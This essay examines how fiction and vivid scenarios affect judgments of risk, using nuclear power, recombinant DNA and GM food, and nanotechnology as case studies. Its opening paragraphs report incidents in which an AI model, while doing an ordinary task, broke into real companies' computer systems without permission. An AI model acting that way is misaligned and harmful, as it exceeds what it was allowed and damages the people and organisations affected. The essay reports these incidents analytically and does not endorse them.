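Suppose someone in 2020 was asked how likely it was that an AI system would break into real companies' computers without permission by 2030. If they answered 0.01% because it sounded like *The Terminator*, they were judging a broad category of events by one detailed plot. Even if that plot was very unlikely, their estimate for the whole category could have been far too low.

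The opposite mistake would be to conclude that the film's story has begun to come true. The incidents are strong evidence that a capable model can do real damage while pursuing an ordinary task, but much weaker evidence for a machine war. That would require many further steps, such as goals beyond the task and coordination between systems, and Anthropic found neither. The incidents also don't show how often models behave this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts came from settings where a model could not have attacked a real system.

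## Nuclear power: public fears, expert estimates and accidents

In 1914, H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which countries fight a war with atomic bombs that keep burning long after they fall. Physicists then knew of no way to build such a weapon. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". He had evidence for this, since the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. The same year, Leo Szilard, a physicist who had read Wells's novel, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

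Frightening stories about atomic energy appeared before the technology existed. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traced images such as death rays and reckless scientists back to the early twentieth century. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, also date the images of dread to the discovery of radioactivity, and argue that nuclear weapons then linked them to reality. By the time nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s, people already associated the atom with ruined cities. In its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an official estimate of accident risks in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed whether a power station could explode like an atom bomb. It cannot, because only 3–5% of the uranium in its fuel is the kind that bombs need.

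Comparing reactors with medical X-rays can help show whether people fear reactors because of radiation or because of bombs. Slovic and colleagues note that X-rays carry similar risks to nuclear power, but people do not dread them and often underestimate their danger. They suggest that nuclear power's association with weapons may explain the difference. But X-rays also differ from reactors in that patients choose to have them, know what they are for and cannot imagine them causing a large-scale disaster.

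### Ordinary years and disastrous ones

In the late 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. According to *Rating the Risks*, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest, above handguns and motorcycles. Active Club members ranked it eighth, and risk experts ranked it much lower.

Baruch Fischhoff recalls being puzzled that the strongest opponents of nuclear power gave it a very low annual death toll, much as the experts did. The difference appeared when the researchers asked how many more people would die if next year were disastrous. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The worst accident considered in the Reactor Safety Study would kill 3,300 people soon after it happened.

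Suppose someone expects 10 deaths in an ordinary year and 100,000 in a disastrous one. If they think one year in 1,000 will be disastrous, they expect an average of about 110 deaths a year, 100 of them from disasters. Statisticians call such rare, extreme outcomes the *tail* of a distribution. If the person thought only one year in 2 million would be disastrous, their average would fall to just over 10. Two people can therefore agree about how many deaths to expect in ordinary and disastrous years but still disagree greatly about the risk, because they disagree about how likely a disaster is.

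The question about a disastrous year told people to assume a disaster, so it measured how severe they thought one would be, not how likely they thought one was. Slovic and colleagues do report that when opponents of nuclear power described the accident they had in mind, they expected a serious one within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. But these were not typical Americans. According to the summary of *Images of disaster*, an article on the same research, most of the data came from two surveys in Eugene, one at the University of Oregon and one of League members.

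The ratings of riskiness did not measure probability judgments either. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' ratings almost perfectly from how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year. When the two sides argued about whether nuclear power was "risky", they partly meant different things by the word.

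### How feelings connect risks and benefits

Opponents of nuclear power also thought it had few benefits. That is a little odd, since a technology's usefulness and its dangers are separate matters. In practice, the two should tend to rise together, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people generally rate a technology's benefits lower when they rate its risks higher.

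The affect heuristic would explain this, because a bad feeling about nuclear power would both raise people's estimate of its risks and lower their estimate of its benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including nuclear power stations. Some had about five seconds for each rating, which left time for little more than a quick impression. Across students, the average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it.

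In the second experiment, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. One described nuclear power's benefits as high because it reduces dependence on imported oil. The average risk rating fell after students read this text, which should not have happened if people judged risks and benefits separately. A text about nuclear power's good safety record also lowered its average risk rating, from 7.48 to 6.61, and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

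The effect did not always appear. Students who read that nuclear power supplied little electricity and that other sources could replace it did not rate it as riskier. The texts also often failed to change even the judgment they were about. When they succeeded, the other judgment moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same link between risks and benefits, and again found that telling people the benefits were low did not change their judgments of risk. They caution that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the link. For example, a student who reads that the government allows and closely inspects nuclear power stations could reason, without any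 particular feeling, that the stations must be worth having.

If the affect heuristic is correct, a film could raise viewers' ratings of nuclear risk by making reactors seem sinister, without giving any information about accidents. It should also make viewers think nuclear power is less useful, which researchers could check. But these experiments used a scale from "not at all risky" to "very risky", so a higher rating could mean that people thought an accident was more likely, more terrible or both.

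### How often reactor cores melt

The most serious reactor accidents begin when cooling fails and the fuel in the core melts. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a core melting, so there was no useful base rate. About 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spent three years estimating the probability of a melt from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. They used fault trees to work out how each system could fail and event trees to trace what would follow.

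The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year with 100 reactors. It predicted that the typical melt would kill nobody, because the building and the ground beneath would trap most of the radioactivity. An accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more would require a large release, unfavorable weather and a crowded area downwind. The study put the probability of such an accident at 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors, about the same as the probability of a meteorite killing that many people in an American town.

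*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) compared this forecast with the actual record. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years, and the paper counted four accidents in which a core melted: Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is about one accident per 3,700 reactor-years. With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 1,442 and one in 13,548.

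| Basis of the estimate | One core melt per |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, for American water-cooled reactors | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Later American and German studies of particular reactors | 2,900 to 250,000 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting's count, worldwide | 3,700 reactor-years |
| American power reactors only, from the same data | 3,731 reactor-years |

If the 1975 figure had applied to every reactor in the world, we would expect less than one melt by 2011, and the chance of four or more would have been about 0.7%. The figure was therefore almost certainly too low for the world as a whole. But Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors and did not offer the figure for the whole world. The reactors at Chernobyl and Dumfries had quite different designs. American power reactors had one melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one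 in that time was about 17%, so the American record alone is only weak evidence that the experts were wrong.

The accident rate also depends on how one counts accidents. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, but Rose and Sweeting counted them as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Counting each reactor gives one melt in about 2,500 reactor-years. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' figure of one in 4,600 excludes Fukushima but includes the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, in a reactor that made material for weapons. The industry has since passed 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. If Rose and Sweeting's count is still four, the rate has fallen to about one in 5,000.

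Critics had doubted the 1975 figure long before Chernobyl. A review committee reported in 1978 that it was "certain that the error bands are understated", and blamed thin data and poor statistics. Slovic and colleagues added that the team had used a method known to produce overconfidence when it asked experts for ranges, a criticism that Yudkowsky later repeated. Critics also worried that a single cause nobody had considered could disable all the backup systems that were meant to fail independently, as happened at Fukushima.

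Experts seem to have been better at judging parts than whole systems. A later guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that experts at first overestimated how often something would start to go wrong. But the Reactor Safety Study included only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and engineers did not model fires in detail until later. An analyst can overestimate the probability of every failure in a fault tree and still underestimate the total risk by leaving other failures out.

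The physicist John Holdren thought this problem made very small probabilities meaningless, because an analysis was more likely to contain a serious mistake than a reactor was to melt down. Reactor makers have since published even smaller figures. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites Westinghouse's claim that its AP1000 reactor would melt down about once in 2 million years. Suppose there is a 99% chance that this is right, and a 1% chance that the analysis missed something and the true rate is once in 1,000 years. A reasonable estimate of the chance of a meltdown in any given year is then about 1 in 95,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake, so even a careful, honest analysis could produce a figure that is a poor guide to what to believe.

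### How many people accidents kill

Official estimates put the harm from Three Mile Island close to zero. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that any extra cancers would be too few to detect. Although the core partly melted, the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll vary widely. Common Dreams' *Don't Be Fooled* (2010), an article opposing nuclear power, cites a 2005 United Nations prediction of about 4,000 eventual deaths among 600,000 people in the affected area, and a toll of 125,000 given by a Ukrainian health minister in 1995. *World Energy Related Disasters Loss of Life Data*, from the pro-nuclear US Nuclear Energy Foundation, mentions a United Nations figure of 9,000 and a Greenpeace figure of 200,000, but says the Greenpeace figure includes deaths unrelated to the accident. Some of these figures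 cover more people or more illnesses than others. Researchers also cannot identify most of the victims, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other.

Rasmussen's team had expected this difficulty. For an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year, they predicted 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million people, who would have 17,000 cancers a year anyway. Nobody could reliably detect such a rise, but over thirty years it would add up to about 5,000 cases. At the same probability, the team predicted fewer than ten early deaths. Comparing the death toll the public expected from a disaster with the 3,300 deaths in the study's worst case was misleading, because that figure covered only early deaths and the respondents may have included later cancers.

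At Fukushima, the response to the accident seems to have killed many more people than radiation did. *World Energy Related Disasters*, another document from the US Nuclear Energy Foundation, reports no direct deaths from the accident but 2,130 "disaster-related deaths" in the prefecture by February 2017. Most were sick or elderly people living in temporary housing and shelters. Rasmussen's team had treated evacuation as a way to get people out of the path of radioactivity. Fear of radiation may have contributed to some of these deaths, and any estimate of how many people a reactor accident would kill depends on whether it includes deaths like these.

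The quarter of respondents who expected at least 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year therefore expected far more than the tolls reported for Three Mile Island and Fukushima, or the United Nations figures for Chernobyl. But the Ukrainian minister's figure and Greenpeace's are both above 100,000. Chernobyl is also an imperfect guide to what Americans should have expected at home, because its reactor had no containment building like those at American plants. Many respondents seem to have overrated the harm, but we can't say by how much.

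The opponents were better at judging frequency. If "a serious accident" means a core melt and "within my lifetime" means the next forty years, a country with 100 reactors has an 18% chance of at least one at the rate in the Reactor Safety Study, and a 66% chance at the rate Rose and Sweeting found. People who thought a serious accident was likely would have been closer to the truth than an expert who relied on the official figure. They were probably wrong to assume that a serious accident would kill a vast number of people. A single question about whether nuclear power is dangerous would combine the judgments of frequency and severity, and could make either side look foolish.

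### The film, the accident and the bomb

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reporter who discovers that a nuclear power station is unsafe, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In one scene, an expert warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began twelve days later.

Slovic and colleagues name *The China Syndrome* as a film that could seriously distort people's judgments of risk, but they did not test this. It is almost impossible to test now because the Three Mile Island accident happened twelve days after the film opened. By the end of March 1979, Americans who had not seen the film were hearing about a real accident every day, and some people probably bought tickets because of the news. If a later poll found more fear among the film's viewers, the cause could be the film, the accident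 or the worries that led them to see it. To isolate the film's effect, a researcher would have had to ask people for probability estimates during those twelve days, preferably after randomly assigning who saw it.

The public dreaded nuclear power before the film and the Three Mile Island accident, so neither can have created that dread. In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues reported that nuclear power evoked more dread than almost any other technology. Slovic and colleagues describe a strong opposition movement that was delaying new power stations before the accident. The accident increased opposition, but people also interpreted it according to what they already believed. Some thought it proved that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, while others thought it proved that the safety systems worked.

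Someone who imagined a nuclear accident killing thousands in 1978 could have got the number from the government rather than from fiction. In 1957, a report for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, described a hypothetical accident that killed 3,400 people and caused $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society recounts that the commission thought such an accident extremely improbable but admitted that nobody would ever know exactly how improbable. The report became a favourite of nuclear power's critics. The commission wanted to refute it, and in 1964 a congressional committee told the commission to update the study. The new estimates were worse because reactors had grown larger.

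People also had reasons to distrust official reassurance. Slovic and colleagues mention doctors who had treated enlarged tonsils with radiation and officials who had let people watch bomb tests from close range. Slovic, Flynn and Layman add that the careless handling of waste from weapons factories left a deep distrust of plans to store waste from power stations. People can reasonably give experts' estimates less weight if experts have been wrong about radiation before. They would then judge an accident more likely, even if availability and affect had no influence on them.

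Nuclear weapons are the most plausible explanation for why reactors seemed so frightening before 1979, although the evidence is circumstantial. Their influence is also hard to separate from that of fiction, because few Americans had seen an atomic explosion except on a screen. Someone who learned to dread radiation from films about nuclear war, such as *On the Beach* (1959), might come to dread power stations too, and a survey question about *The China Syndrome* would not detect the earlier films' influence.

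The 2019 television series *Chernobyl* raises a different problem because it dramatises a real accident. Viewers who become more worried may be learning facts or reacting to things the writers invented. At least one claim in the series would make a good test. A scientist warns that molten fuel could reach tanks of water and cause an explosion of two to four megatons, as powerful as a large hydrogen bomb, but steam could not release nearly that much energy. A researcher could randomly assign people to watch that episode or something else, then ask them for the probability that a failing nuclear power station would explode with the force of a nuclear bomb. The right answer is practically zero, so if viewers gave a higher figure than the control group, the episode would have inflated their estimate.

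## Genetic engineering: public fears and the record since 1973

The scientists doing the experiments were the first to warn the public about genetic engineering, and they did so before anything had gone wrong. Novels and films became part of the argument almost at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the fear came from fiction and how much from the scientists.

The technique that worried them was recombinant DNA, which moves genes between species. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains how a researcher cuts open a small loop of bacterial DNA, joins a piece of another organism's DNA to it and puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. By 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had done this with genes from other bacteria and from a frog. The added DNA is usually less than a thousandth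 of the bacterium's own, so the result is still almost entirely bacterial. But scientists, not just journalists, made the comparison with monsters. Cohen's *The Manipulation of Genes* began with the Sphinx, the Minotaur and the Chimera, and his team called their molecules chimeras.

### The hazards that scientists named

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and its genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack later drew a comparison from history rather than fiction, calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

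In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists feared that altered *E. coli* might spread among people, pass its new genes to other bacteria and perhaps make cancer more common. They gave no probabilities and said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

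In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume behind suitable barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and matched precautions to each. They admitted that the risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and that many hazards might prove less serious or less probable than they suspected. Some experiments still had to wait, including those that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

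Neither document shows that its signatories thought a disaster likely, since even a small chance of one could justify a short delay.

### Where Andromeda and Frankenstein came in

In Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), filmed in 1971, a microbe from space kills almost everyone in a small town and later eats through the seals of the underground laboratory where scientists are studying it. The historian Luis Campos says in an interview, *'The Andromeda Strain'* (Science History Institute, 2025), that he found the story all over the letters and minutes of the recombinant DNA debate. An early example is a 1974 editorial in the biology journal *BioScience*, headlined "Andromeda Strain?", which warned of "appalling dangers to the human race". Other fiction had already come up in May 1973, when *Medical World News* promised its readers "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical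 Potentials", according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States.

Biologists were using the film *The Andromeda Strain* as a reference point before Asilomar. Campos argues that they found fiction helpful for imagining what might happen, and came to see it as a problem once they could no longer control how journalists and politicians used it. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers "erupted with scare headlines" after Asilomar. Berg said he had read the book and seen the film, but that an Andromeda strain was "unlikely" because his methods moved genes around without creating new ones. In a 1976 memo, Stanford's licensing office worried that the university might share the blame if a researcher released an Andromeda strain. This worry was about reputation, and the office could have held it while thinking such a release almost impossible.

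The novel seems more likely to have given people a name for the danger than to have given scientists the idea. The hazards the scientists listed came from things they already knew, such as the tumours SV40 caused in hamsters, and none of them resembles a germ from space. The novel could still have influenced their original fears, because it came out two years before Pollack's telephone call.

The best-known comparison of genetic engineering to Frankenstein came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research. At a public hearing in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (Cambridge Day, 2026). In a press release quoted in the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he said that a tiny microorganism could be as destructive as "a full scale monster". It is risky to infer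 from these remarks how likely he thought such a disaster was, because he had a long feud with Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

Residents also had a reason for alarm that didn't come from fiction. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' voluntary pause as a sign of guilt, reasoning that nobody would accept limits on harmless work. This inference was partly reasonable, because scientists are more likely to stop their own experiments when the danger is real. The pause was therefore some evidence of danger, and probably better evidence than a film.

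The city suspended the riskier experiments and appointed seven residents to study the question, among them a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the national rules with a few extra restrictions, Talbot reports, and the council, including Vellucci, made the recommendations law in 1977. Frankenstein may have influenced the first hearing, but it did not decide the outcome. The board's decision was about policy, however, and its members could have approved the research either because they thought an accident improbable or because they trusted the safeguards.

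### How researchers tested the danger

The microbiologist Bernard Davis thought the public debate had left out most of the steps between an experiment and an epidemic. In a January 1977 lecture, which The Harvard Crimson printed as *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, he listed these steps for experiments that put random pieces of animal DNA into *E. coli*. The DNA would have to contain something harmful, and a worker would have to swallow the bacteria. The bacteria would then have to survive in the gut despite decades of adaptation to laboratory life, the burden of the extra DNA and deliberate changes that weakened them.

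Davis gave no figures for these steps, but invented ones show how the argument works. If each of the five has a probability of 1% given the steps before it, the probability of all five is 1 in 10 billion. The chance of even one serious infection in ten million attempts would then be about 1 in 1,000. This result depends heavily on the steps being separate obstacles. If getting past just one of the steps guaranteed getting past the next, the chance over ten million attempts would rise to about 10%.

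An epidemic would also require the infection to spread. Davis cited the record of the army's germ laboratory at Camp Detrick, where 423 workers' infections were recorded in 25 years of handling some of the most contagious organisms known. None had spread to anyone outside the laboratory.

Researchers also tested some of the steps. In England, people took far larger doses of K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, than an accident would deliver, and the bacteria disappeared from their stools within days. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that the geneticist Roy Curtiss had volunteered at Asilomar to engineer a strain that would destroy itself outside the laboratory. American rules came to require such bacteria for some experiments, with fewer than 1 in 100 million able to survive for a day under natural conditions. Scientists weakened them by, for example, making them sensitive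 to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients rarely found outside the laboratory.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tested the fear about tumour viruses. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Opponents had sued to stop the experiment but lost in March 1978. Mice that swallowed the bacteria, the route that had worried Pollack, did not become infected. The experiment tested only one virus in one animal, so it could not prove that every such combination was harmless.

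Expert opinion had already shifted by then. Participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Berg lowered his estimate of the risk that year. Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the first rules in June 1976, admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote them should have consulted specialists in infection, who knew how improbable such a change was. If the experts' early estimates of the risk were too high, their limited knowledge of infection explains this at least as well as a film does.

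The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, exempting some experiments and lowering the precautions for most others, and then kept loosening them every few months. In 1983, Talbot reported that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones with no demonstrated hazard. Suppose this amounted to 10,000 laboratory-years. If the true rate of detectable accidents had been 3 in 10,000 laboratory-years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record by itself could not exclude a rate that high. The record is now far larger, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the research in the fifty years after the hearings.

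A good safety record can mean that precautions worked rather than that the danger was small. But scientists went on to do many of the same experiments with much weaker precautions, and the feared diseases still did not appear, which is some evidence that the danger was small.

### What opponents of modified food believe

Opponents of genetically modified crops revived the comparison to Frankenstein in the 1990s with the word "Frankenfood". By then the worry had shifted from something escaping from a laboratory to something people would eat.

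In several rounds of Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, people had to say whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. All tomatoes contain genes, but fewer than half of Europeans rejected the statement. Commentators often cite this result as proof that the public is confused, but the question tests knowledge of biology, not how likely people think a modified tomato is to hurt them. A person could expect harm or not, whichever answer they gave.

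Questions about safety come closer to measuring perceived risk. GMWatch's *Europeans wary of GMO foods*, an article on a site that campaigns against the technology, reports a 2010 survey in which nearly 60% of Europeans thought modified food threatened their own and their families' health, and 70% thought it fundamentally unnatural. At least a tenth therefore called it unnatural without calling it a threat to health. But these figures don't show how likely people thought the harm was.

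*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) examined whether risk mattered to opponents at all. In a representative sample of Americans, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. They were also more disgusted than other people by the thought of eating such food. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), based on a survey of 1,599 people, classed 53% of Americans, 73% of Germans and 85% of the French as absolute opponents, meaning that they wanted a ban "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

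Taken literally, this would mean that most opponents' objections don't depend on the probability of harm. Persuading them that the food was safe would correct any mistaken estimate of the risk but would not change their opposition.

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) did not take literally the claim by some people that the risks of modified food don't matter. They reanalysed the 2016 data and found that among the supposed absolutists, perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgments as disgust did. On their reading, these people were answering a hypothetical question they didn't really accept. Someone convinced that modified food is dangerous may be unable to take seriously a version in which the risks are minor, and may tick the strongest answer available.

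Gray and Schein's result makes it hard to believe that opponents are indifferent to harm. But their belief in harm may have followed their opposition, because people who already dislike a technology tend to rate its risks higher, as the affect heuristic predicts. Perceived harm also reflects more than probability. The evidence fits a mixture of opponents, some who expect harm and others who object to tampering with nature or would object even to a safe product.

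People who expect harm from the genetically engineered crops now on sale have little evidence for it. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. Among other things, it compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten genetically engineered food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little, and found no pattern of extra illness. The committee warned that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect. Still, a high probability estimate for serious harm from approved crops looks inflated. The review can't refute moral objections to the crops, since these aren't probability judgments.

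### Why safe crops say little about engineered pathogens

A company that modifies maize wants it to feed people or resist insects, tests it before selling it, and can stop selling it. Someone who engineers a pathogen as a weapon wants it to spread from person to person, which nobody tries to make maize do. We would expect approved maize to be safe to eat whether or not engineered pathogens are very dangerous, so its safety is almost no evidence about the danger of those pathogens.

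Davis's argument doesn't apply to deliberate attacks either, because it was about organisms scientists might make by accident. An attacker could start with a microbe that already infects people, choose a harmful gene instead of waiting for a random one, and release the result. With the invented figures used earlier, making three of the five steps certain would raise the probability from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000 per attempt. The scientists at Asilomar recognized part of this distinction in 1975, when they let most research resume but held back work with the most dangerous pathogens.

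Biosecurity specialists tend to treat such an attack as unlikely but potentially enormous in its effects. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, a book chapter on research that could serve both peaceful and hostile ends, quotes a policy framework that calls the use of biological weapons "a low probability high impact risk". In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain levels of skill in virology. These figures cover accidents as well as attacks, and natural pathogens as well as engineered ones. A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 6% over twenty years, which is not negligible.

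Some of the newest warnings concern organisms that nobody has made. In 2024, scientists described the risks of "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural microbes. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms. As in 1974, the people giving the warning work in the field and have no past accidents from which to estimate the risk.

Words like "Frankenstein" and "Andromeda strain" can refer to any of these dangers, although each would cause harm in a different way and different evidence is relevant to each.

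| Feared harm | How it would come about | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory bacterium causes disease | It picks up a harmful gene by accident, infects a worker and spreads | Survival tests, the polyoma experiment and decades of laboratory work |
| A modified crop harms people who eat it | The plant makes something toxic or allergenic | Food testing and the health of people who eat it |
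| An engineered pathogen causes an epidemic | Someone makes a microbe more harmful or contagious, and it escapes or they release it | What such microbes can do, who is able to make them and who might want to |

Someone who associates all three with one film can overestimate some risks and underestimate others. They may fear a modified tomato because the film was about a plague, or hear that the tomato is safe and conclude that warnings about engineered plagues are exaggerated too. Crichton's microbe fits no row of the table because it came from space and nobody had engineered it.

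## Nanotechnology: self-copying machines in fiction and in forecasts

Crichton also wrote *Prey* (2002), a novel about swarms of tiny self-copying robots, but this time he took the danger from a forecast. The engineer Eric Drexler had described self-copying machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which was mostly optimistic about them.

Nanotechnology is work on materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, 2004) found that the field's many activities shared only their tiny scale. The word therefore covers both a sunscreen with very fine particles and a self-copying machine that nobody has built, so someone with an opinion about "nanotechnology" may be thinking of either.

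### From assemblers to grey goo

Drexler proposed the *assembler*, a molecular machine that would build things by pushing atoms or molecules together. It would place each piece according to a design, whereas chemists usually mix substances in a liquid and let them react. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything that could exist, but they could build more assemblers. This matters because one assembler alone would be far too small to make anything useful.

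Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and it and all its descendants each make one copy per hour. After 40 hours there would be about a trillion machines, weighing about a gram in total. After 100 hours, if they still had energy and raw materials, they would weigh more than a trillion tonnes.

Drexler warned that machines able to run on sunlight and natural chemicals might escape and outcompete living things, and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as *grey goo*. The name is meant to emphasize that machines able to wipe out all life could be less interesting than a weed, though they need not be literally grey or gooey.

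Many more people heard of the idea when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in Wired (2000). Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and found it calming, because Drexler promised that technology would solve many problems. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999, another physicist told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its section on dangers.

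Joy now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", and wrote that a simple laboratory accident could cause grey goo. He gave no probability for such an accident. He mentioned the Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, but said he changed his mind because of a physicist's news about molecular circuits. Such circuits are still far from a machine that can copy itself.

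In *Prey*, Crichton changed the danger of self-copying machines to suit a novel. University of Toronto Magazine describes the book's flying robots as evolving, infecting people and making them melt. The change fits good-story bias, because characters can fight a swarm but could do little about goo that consumed the biosphere in days.

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that factories would not need free-living replicators. A machine that survives in the wild must find its own energy and materials and carry instructions for making all its parts. A machine fixed inside a factory can get these from outside, and stops when someone cuts them off. Phoenix and Drexler argued that systems without self-copying machines would be safer, simpler and more efficient.

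Their argument gives good reason to think that a manufacturer is unlikely to release grey goo by accident, just as a carmaker has no reason to build a car that forages for steel. But someone could still build a replicator on purpose. The Institute of Physics, which published the paper, titled its announcement *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) but described runaway replicators as "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics".

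### What the public had heard

The idea of grey goo could not have frightened many people who had never heard of nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviewed 20 research documents for a network of science museums. It found that fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology, and no more than 20% could define it at all. In one survey, some people thought "nano" was a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother.

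Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie telephoned 1,536 Americans in 2004 and asked which of five risks of nanotechnology it was most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) gives the results:

| Most important risk to avoid | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy through surveillance | 32% |
| An arms race | 24% |
| Tiny particles building up in the body | 19% |
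| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrollable spread of self-copying robots | 12% |

These answers show people's priorities, not their probability judgments. Someone could put the robots last because they seemed impossible, or because a loss of privacy seemed almost certain.

Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein came closer to measuring judged probability in a 2004 survey of 706 Americans. Flagg reports that 60% agreed that nanotechnology may lead to a loss of privacy, while 16% agreed that it "may lead to the uncontrollable spread of very tiny self-replicating robots". But "may" is vague, and a person who thought the chance of this was one in a million could reasonably have agreed.

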